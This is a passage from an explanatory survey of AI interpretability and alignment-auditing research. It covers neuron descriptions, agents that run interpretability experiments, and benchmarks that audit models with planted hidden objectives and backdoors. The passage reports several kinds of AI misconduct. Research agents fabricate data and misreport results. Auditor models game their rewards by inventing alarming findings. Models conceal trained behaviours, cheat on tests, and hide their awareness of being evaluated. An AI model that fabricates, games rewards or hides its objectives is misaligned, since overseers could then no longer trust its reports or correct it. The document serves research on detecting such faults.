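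These findings depend on the J-lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' contributions into concepts. The J-lens averages the effects of changes at many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and that a corrected version of the lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The exact share of mixed neurons might therefore change with a better lens.

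Theoretical arguments also suggest that neurons should be fairly clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks squeeze extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and compressing everywhere would cause too much interference between features. Linsefors also points to a method for splitting a network's weights into separate working parts, which finds fewer parts than there are neurons. If each neuron took part in many unrelated computations, one might expect the method to find more.

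*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes replies from prominent critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

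Potts made his comment before Goodfire published its measurements, so "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that neurons in at least one model can be described. The word still fits the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

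Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Cammarata is estimating what share of neurons have a job that a person can name. Hilton is describing how much of a model's workings people understand, including how the neurons combine. Cammarata has since said that what he reported is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. His position is therefore closer to Nanda's than the reaction to the essay suggests.

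The measurements of 23 open models show why the combinations are a problem. inneratom-ai allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons it needed per token:

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
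| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The study does not measure whether each neuron is interpretable, so it cannot refute Cammarata's estimate.

inneratom-ai also found that some of the apparent order in mixture-of-experts models comes from the router. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, all of that expert's neurons will look specialised. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

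Any claim that neurons are understandable needs a control, because people and language models are good at finding patterns in noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Meloux and colleagues point out that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. An agent that describes neurons should therefore do much worse on an untrained copy of the network. If it does about as well, its descriptions reveal little about what the network has learned.

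### How much of the progress came from AI labour

The share of neurons that researchers call interpretable has gone from 1.7% to about 90% in three years. This increase does not measure progress by AI, because the network and the standard changed as well as the model writing the descriptions. OpenAI studied a network from 2019, and Cammarata studied a much more recent one. The standard was a score on a prediction test in OpenAI's study, and a judgement about whether a neuron has one main function in Cammarata's.

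Several of the most important steps depended on a better choice of what to study. The improvement in InceptionV1 came from changes to the network's architecture. Ten months before Goodfire's study, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's features. They traced the neurons' effects with gradients, a standard calculation that doesn't need an agent. Shone and Dunlap made progress by examining what neurons contribute to the output.

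More labour may not help if a research tool leaves out relevant information. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the text before each token, so a thousand agents using the same tool would have missed it too.

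AI labour matters more once researchers know where to look. It takes a series of small experiments to trace a neuron's connections, group its uses, write a description and look for cases where the description fails. A large model has far too many neurons for people to do this by hand. The comparison by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando comes closest to isolating the value of this labour, because it keeps the features fixed and varies only the amount of testing. Its win rates are not clearly better than chance, although examples like the French feature show that testing can correct errors.

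A cleaner experiment would have today's agents describe GPT-2 XL with the tools of 2023, and have GPT-4 describe a current model with today's tools. If the agents still couldn't explain most of GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 did well on the current model, better agents would explain little of the improvement. For now, the evidence suggests that people found better things to describe and AI made it practical to describe many of them.

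### From a million descriptions to one behaviour

Even a complete and correct catalogue of the neurons in GPT-2 small would not explain how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, because attention heads, not neurons, copy Mary's name to the output. A catalogue of the heads would help, but an explanation must also include the order in which they act and how each affects the next.

With larger models, researchers also have to choose which descriptions to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a typical token. A person reading one description per second would need almost 80 hours to read the descriptions for one token, and an answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many are "boring" because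 they concern syntax or the particular words the model uses to express a decision. Its researchers have tried averaging the model's activity over a whole conversation turn before extracting features, so that they have fewer to read.

Agents can do some of the selecting. The system built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando includes a search that starts from a topic, such as Spanish. It runs Spanish and other text through the network, uses statistical tests to find features that are more active for Spanish, and has a language model screen these candidates, keeping between 0.2% and 4% of them. This works well when someone already knows what to search for, but a search for explosives will not find the features behind a model's habit of flattering its user, however well an earlier agent described them.

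Even with the right descriptions, researchers know only what was active, not whether the behaviour depended on it. They have to intervene to find out, and a single intervention may not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly stood for concepts related to that fact, so people can understand them individually, but no single neuron is the reason for the answer.

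Small errors also add up. Suppose an explanation runs through ten neurons in a row, and each description has a 90% chance of being right about what its neuron does in this case. If the errors are independent, all ten descriptions are right only about 35% of the time. So even if each neuron's description has a detection score of 95%, most explanations built from these descriptions could still be wrong.

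A large set of neuron descriptions is most useful as an index. An investigator who wants to know why a model broke into a computer system can search the descriptions for a few dozen neurons that might have contributed, then switch them off one at a time or together. AI agents can now run these experiments too, and the results can refute an explanation of the behaviour itself.

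## AI agents that run interpretability experiments

A language model that describes a neuron from a list of passages can use only the evidence it receives. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT let a language model agent collect its own evidence. They wrote more than 2,000 functions that behave somewhat like parts of a neural network. The agent could try any input and see the output, but could not read the function's code. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An agent that tries only Japan and Mexico will miss this exception, which appears only with inputs such as Peru.

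The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to get the overall rule right and miss the exceptions. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham suggests that the agent took too few samples where a function behaved irregularly. Its descriptions became much more accurate when the researchers gave it relevant inputs to start from.

The group's next agent, MAIA, worked on real neurons in image-processing networks. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4V tools to find the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit them. For example, MAIA could test whether a neuron responds to bow ties or to the pets wearing them by generating an image of a child in a bow tie. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's activations on new images about as well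 as descriptions by human experts with the same tools. But people still had to steer the agent, because it tended to seek confirmation of its ideas and draw conclusions from too few images.

Both agents experimented by changing a component's inputs. To find out how much a model's answer depends on a component, an agent also has to change the component's outputs.

### One attention head, step by step

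Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that can do this and tested it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It receives 20 example sentences and a list of components that human researchers have already found to matter, and has to work out what each component does. One of these components was head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), a name mover in the Mary-and-John circuit.

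The agent started with results the researchers had computed in advance. At the final "to", the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. When Gregory was the giver, for example, 81% of its attention went to Joseph. The agent also had results from the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into a prediction of the next word. The name the head attended to often got a probability above 90%.

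The agent proposed five hypotheses. For example, the head might pick out the recipient of a gift, the other person regardless of the action, or whichever name came first. To tell them apart, the agent wrote new sentences. In some, people talked or listened to each other instead of giving things. In others, the agent changed the order of the names or added a third person.

These sentences show where the head looks, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test that, the agent used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces for a different sentence. Suppose the model is completing the sentence about Mary and John. The agent runs the model on this sentence and records the probability of "Mary". It then runs the model on another sentence, in which Tom gives something to Anna, and saves the output of head 9.9 at the last word. Finally, it runs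 the first sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual:

effect = P("Mary" with the replaced output) − P("Mary" originally)

If the effect is negative, the head was helping the model answer "Mary". If "Anna" becomes more likely, the head's output carries the name itself. If nothing changes, either the head doesn't matter or its output is nearly the same for both sentences, so the agent should try a sentence that differs in another way. Replacing a head's output with an average, as the original researchers did, shows how much the head matters. Patching can also show what information the head carries, because the agent chooses how the two sentences differ.

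The agent concluded that head 9.9 finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name. It reported that removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16, and that the head did not respond the same way to companies or planets.

This is close to the published description of a name mover, but the agent concluded that the head picks the person who isn't acting, whereas the original study found that the circuit rules out the name that occurs twice. Both rules give the same answer in the example sentences, because the giver is always the person named twice. The sentence "Mary came in, Mary looked thirsty, so John gave a drink to" would distinguish the two rules, because Mary is named twice but isn't the giver. In its work on this circuit, the agent tried a sentence with a different kind of repetition, "David and Lisa met David's friend.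 Lisa gave", but both names occur twice in it.

The agent also concluded from patching that the head carries information about structure and position, not about particular names. That is hard to reconcile with its logit-lens results, in which the head strongly promoted a particular name. One possible explanation is that the agent replaced the output of only one name mover while the others continued to promote the original name.

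### Agreement with the experts

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six published circuit analyses, covering tasks such as completing acronyms, comparing years and remembering which box contains which object. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those of the human researchers. The agent was competitive with the experts but did not consistently match them.

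The researchers also tried a simpler, one-pass system. A program ran a fixed set of experiments, using randomly chosen sentences for the patching, and Claude wrote its descriptions from the results without running more experiments. This system did about as well as the agent, so letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

The scoring may have been too coarse. GPT-5 only had to match each of the agent's descriptions to one of two to seven expert descriptions, so the agent got no credit for being more precise. In the circuit that keeps track of boxes, the experts gave 40 of the 64 heads the same role, so a system that repeated that description for every head would agree with them 62.5% of the time.

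Some of the expert descriptions were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of a small model called Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also found that some of the heads in the box circuit said to fetch the right object do not reliably do so. An agent graded against these expert descriptions would lose marks for describing the heads accurately.

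Agreement with experts can also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. They could easily have missed this because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, and it made mistakes.

Claude could also guess the answer. It said that it did not know the published circuit for the boxes task, but then described a procedure much like the one in the paper. Few procedures would plausibly solve such a simple task, so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being right even if the paper is kept out of the training data.

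To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They mixed each real result with a shuffled copy of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both the agent and the one-pass system did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If Claude were only reciting the published answer, it would have done about as well at α = 1, where none of the real result is left in place. Below 0.7, the noise made little difference, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have filled in the gaps from memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. At α = 0.7, a name that really gets 81% of the attention keeps at least 24%. If the shuffling moves the false peak to a different word in each sentence, someone comparing ten sentences could still find the right name.

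### Swapping one head for another

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not need an expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same after researchers swap them. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to, and another that determines what information it passes on from them. The researchers swapped each set in turn between two heads, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

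In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 scores 0.5, and a head closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score.

Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent and the one-pass system both averaged around zero, which is better than random but usually worse than the experts. Single runs sometimes beat the experts. On the acronym circuit, the best run of each system scored 0.30, while the experts' grouping scored 0.16. Researchers could therefore run an agent many times and keep the most coherent result.

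The swap test checks which heads belong together, but not what they do. If an agent correctly grouped the name movers but mislabeled them as punctuation detectors, its score would not change.

### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can avoid both doubtful labels and memorised answers by using purpose-built circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small networks. Other researchers had made these networks by translating short programs into network weights and retraining them until the weights looked more natural. Because the programs are available, Khan and colleagues could say what each of the 163 components does.

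The HyVE agent studies one component at a time. It observes the component, states a hypothesis, writes code for an intervention and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it tries again, up to a total of three hypotheses.

One of the networks outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x, so the sequence c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE found that the first layer of neurons produced very different output for x than for any other letter, and hypothesized that the layer detects x. It tested this by replacing the layer's output for x with its output for c. The effect was about 0.97, on a scale where 1 normally means that the network responds entirely as if it had processed the other letter. The reverse replacement gave 0.99. Interventions in naturally trained models rarely give such clear results.

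Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two people also rated the quality of the planned tests for 17 components, from 0 for a plan that does not test the hypothesis to 2 for one that fully does:

| Model | Component roles right | Tasks right | Code that ran without error | Quality of test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
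| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The 79% for component roles is only 15 percentage points better than a simple guessing strategy. HyVE chose from five roles, three of which occur only in layers of neurons and two only in attention heads. Always choosing the most common role for a component's type would be right 64% of the time. The agent's written descriptions are a harder test, and none of the models averaged more than 0.59 out of 1 for them.

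The agent can also work out many of the tasks without studying the circuit, because it sees examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network, so it guessed what the network does without any evidence of how the network does it.

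The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most of their failures came in testing those hypotheses. In a network that detects spam words, for instance, part of one agent's hypothesis was that a layer combines information from earlier words, but its planned experiment did not test that part. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of programming errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were weaker. Better software tools could fix many of the programming errors, but not the weak test designs.

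Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. Other researchers had found a circuit that the model uses to add three numbers. Some components in this circuit produce output that points to the right answer, even though removing them makes little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a suggestive signal for a cause. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but Gemini's results show that a good score on small artificial circuits does not guarantee a good one on a real model.

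### Results with newer models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten more recent agents on a different kind of search. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and looks for the feature that best matches it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma 2 models. It writes its own test passages, sees which features respond, and submits one feature. The researchers then use passages and prompts that the agent has not seen to compare its choice with a reference feature selected by experts.

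Each feature gets three scores. The first measures how strongly it responds to the concept relative to the other features in the dictionary. The second measures how well it separates the concept from similar text, such as Portuguese from English sentences about Portuguese. The third measures how well it steers the model. The researchers add the feature's pattern to the model's activations while the model writes, and a language model judges how far the text moves towards the concept. With a good Portuguese feature, the model introduces itself in Portuguese when someone asks in English who it is.

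The best agent overall, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 out of a nominal 100, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The experts' features averaged 85.6. The agents came close to the experts at separating the concept from similar text, where the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts 98.9. But a feature can respond to exactly the right text and still have little effect on what the model writes, and the agents did much worse at steering, where the best scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

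The agents ran some good experiments, but they sometimes disregarded the results. Looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tested "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which also activated the feature, so it concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model sensibly compared matching sentences in Portuguese and English, but it submitted a feature with a higher activation on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed it as negligible.

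The scoring method explains part of the gap between agents and experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the languages perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature. The feature still scored only 64 overall because it activated weakly compared with other features. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' results with features that experts had already selected, not with people doing the same search under the same conditions, so the scores do not show whether an agent is faster or better than a person.

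Other agents start with a claim to test instead of a component or a concept. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems the main claims of 16 recent papers, mostly about how models work internally, but not the papers or their code. Each system had to design and run its own experiments, and three human experts graded the work. Mechanist, a group of agents with a library of 32 research methods, scored between 83% and 92% for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The grades measure how well the systems carried out the research after someone else had found a claim worth testing.

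Mechanist also used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for new findings. One study tested how a model handles prompts in which a person believes something false. For example, James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. In a small open model, Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, but barely affected accuracy about the facts. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21%. Switching off random heads made little difference. The agents switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, the crude method that gave noisy results in the Mary-and-John study, so the sizes of these effects should be rechecked. Even so, the experiment separates two abilities that a simple test of the model's answers could confuse.

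Newer models do not necessarily benefit from better tools for looking inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, points out that current tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents. These tools include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. An agent that misreads two numbers from a simple experiment may do no better with a more elaborate tool.

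### Working with research agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, by Bissell, Byun and Balsam, describes several months of using agents in the company's own interpretability research, where the agents often lacked the well-defined task and stopping point that a benchmark provides. A coding agent can run tests to see whether its software works, but a research agent has to judge whether a negative result is final or the experiment was faulty. The company's agents were too optimistic in these judgments.

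When a bug or a missing dataset blocked an experiment, agents sometimes invented data and plotted the trend they expected. Others presented weak results as meaningful, or highlighted the one input in a hundred that worked. Some accepted 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when a bug had caused it. Goodfire had other agents review the work, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Researchers have since built tools that check an agent's claims against its code and data.

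Goodfire's most useful change was to give its agents notebooks, documents in which code runs in small pieces and the results appear beside it. An agent can correct one piece and continue, whereas a trivial mistake near the end of an ordinary script can force it to reload a large model and start over. People can also follow what the agent did, which matters because Goodfire found that human checking was the main limit on how many experiments its agents could usefully run.

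Agents can run many experiments in parallel, and unreviewed experiments don't block related work the way unreviewed software does. But nobody knows which results to believe until someone checks them.

These studies scored agents' answers on tasks that people had already prepared by locating the circuit, naming the concept or supplying the claim. None of them measured whether agents speed up research. That would require comparing how long people take to reach a reliable answer with and without an agent, including the time they spend checking its work.

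An agent that scores well may still save little time. Suppose a person needs three hours to explain one component of the Llama circuit and one hour to check an agent's explanation, and starts again whenever the explanation is not fully correct. Ten components take 30 hours without an agent and 16 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got eight right. They take 22 hours with GPT-5.4 and 37 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is longer than working by hand. These figures assume that a person can recognise a wrong explanation within an hour. HyVE's raters could compare its explanations with a list of correct roles, but no such list exists for a new circuit.

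## AI agents that study and correct model behaviour

Developers who want to know whether a new model is safe usually start with the whole model and a worry that it does something they never intended, rather than with a particular circuit or concept. They can have one AI agent audit the model for such behaviour and another try to train it away. Researchers judge both kinds of agent by a score, which can improve without anybody learning why the model behaves as it does.

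### Planting a behaviour and hiding the answer

Researchers test an auditor on a model with a known fault, which they create by training the model to behave oddly. They give the auditor the model without saying what is wrong and see whether it finds the fault. In 2025, Anthropic ran this kind of test with human auditors. Its model had learned 52 ways to exploit errors in a reward model, a second model that grades answers during training. Four teams received the model and a sample of its training data for an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and other behaviours with the same cause. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the model's hidden objective.

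People can play this auditing game only once per model because they then know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced three such agents at Anthropic in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One looks for hidden goals, using chat and data analysis among other tools. Another writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Anthropic also used this agent to assess Claude 4, which had no planted behaviours. It found several behaviours that the company later described, including a drift towards what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss".

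Petri, an open-source tool, automates the same kind of conversation. It gives an auditing model a set of probing tools and a library of "seeds", short instructions that each describe a scenario to try (Rosu and Wang, 2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*). A seed might tell the auditor to put the model being tested in charge of a company's email and let it discover that the company plans to replace the model. The auditor turns the seed into a multi-turn conversation, and the transcript is scored for how worrying the tested model's behaviour was. Petri can only find behaviour that its scenarios bring out, so its results depend heavily on the seeds.

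Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They taught each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it, and trained the models not to confess in one of two ways, which produced 56 models in total. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

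With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tools put the model in an unfamiliar position. The agent can write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue with no sign that it is in a conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may give it away in another role. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them:

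| Tools in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three text tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from given first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
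| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses per investigation is generous. If no investigation produced more than one right guess, only about one guess in 28 was right with chat alone, and about one in 17 with the best tool. A developer with no answer key would have to test all ten. The benchmark also has no unaltered models, so an agent faces no penalty for suspecting every model.

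Some of the successful audits still produced more than a lucky guess. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers almost never showed this favouritism in ordinary chat. When the agent had it write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Anyone can repeat that comparison, and the result predicts how the model will treat other users. But the benchmark only requires the agent to identify the behaviour. Anthropic's human teams also had to explain what caused it, which is harder and more useful to developers deciding what to change.

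### Evidence the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that good evidence often did not help the agent. The agent never had the model continue plain text in two thirds of the investigations where it could have. One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns just the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery.

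Misleading evidence harmed the agents' investigations. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Petri's standard seeds are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so agents that read its summaries looked for things like self-preservation. These agents identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for the agent with chat alone, but their success with the model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

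Across the whole benchmark, the best tools that only prompt the model under investigation helped the agent more than any tool that used the model's activations. On one version of a model that opposes AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder, which uses activations, raised the agent's success from one investigation in 16 to eight. Two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned not to confess only from examples. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and whose training also penalised confessions, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a real faulty model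 would resemble.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves a strong bias in its activations, from which simple tools can recover the subject. An agent that could read this bias did much better than agents that could only prompt the model. But most of the trace disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text. A fault that develops by accident, over months of training on varied data, may leave no such trace. Success rates on planted behaviours could therefore overstate how well tools that examine a model's internals would find accidental faults.

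### Auditors that learn to audit

Haiku 4.5 is only moderately good at auditing other models. Rosu and Wang tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. They first rewarded the auditor according to Petri's score for how concerning the target model's conduct was, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then rewarded investigations that identified a planted behaviour, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established. Both are cases of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

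A third reward, given to the better of two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, as chosen by a judge, worked better. Rosu and Wang also found that the auditor raised too many false alarms unless it practised on some models with nothing planted in them. In their best version, such models made up half of the practice. After this training, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its conversations also became more realistic, but its realism score was still low at 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6. Low realism is a serious weakness in an audit, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

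The training changed the auditor's method as well as its score. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy. The auditors that had hacked their rewards bullied the target or pressed it for a confession. The best auditor, trained with a reward that favoured good investigations over dramatic ones, varied the wording and the scenario, treated each reply as a data point, and worked out what the target's behaviour depended on. This kind of work can produce an explanation of the behaviour.

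### What the inside of a network adds

Shone and Dunlap's method of comparing neurons before and after training gives auditors another way to investigate a model. In Part 2 of their study, they applied it to models with backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad conduct, and models that had picked up a trait from training data that never mentioned it. In all three cases, the comparison led to neurons behind the new behaviour. Most of these neurons already had a recognisable function, which the training reused. An auditor can therefore use the changed neurons to form a hypothesis about the behaviour, then test it by switching those neurons off.

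The same study contains an example of a score that improved for the wrong reason. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and they judge success by how badly the model then does on questions about that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appear to have hidden the facts instead of removing them, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Such a model looks safe by its test score, but a developer who knows how the method works would expect that somebody could recover the facts.

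Neurons are practical because researchers can use them without training a separate tool. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

The model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to translate activations into sentences has also proved useful to auditors. Agents using it beat other agents on a test that required them to fully investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.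 Questioning the model would not reliably have revealed this awareness, which affects how far developers can trust all the audit's other results.

Anthropic has also tried to make models do the auditor's job by describing their own behaviour. It trained one small add-on across many models with known planted behaviours so that each model describes its planted behaviour. The add-on also elicits an accurate description when attached to a model with a new behaviour. This method is quick and takes few resources, but an auditor still has to test whether each description is true.

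### One problem, nine agents

Besides using agents to find faults in models, researchers have started using them to search for new training methods that correct those faults. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with automated researchers, which are agents that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results with little human direction. The experiment concerned weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Anthropic cares about this kind of training because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

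The teacher was a small open model with half a billion weights, and the student had four billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. Without any help, the student can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its good judgements. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the student's accuracy after training under the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, which means it does almost as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

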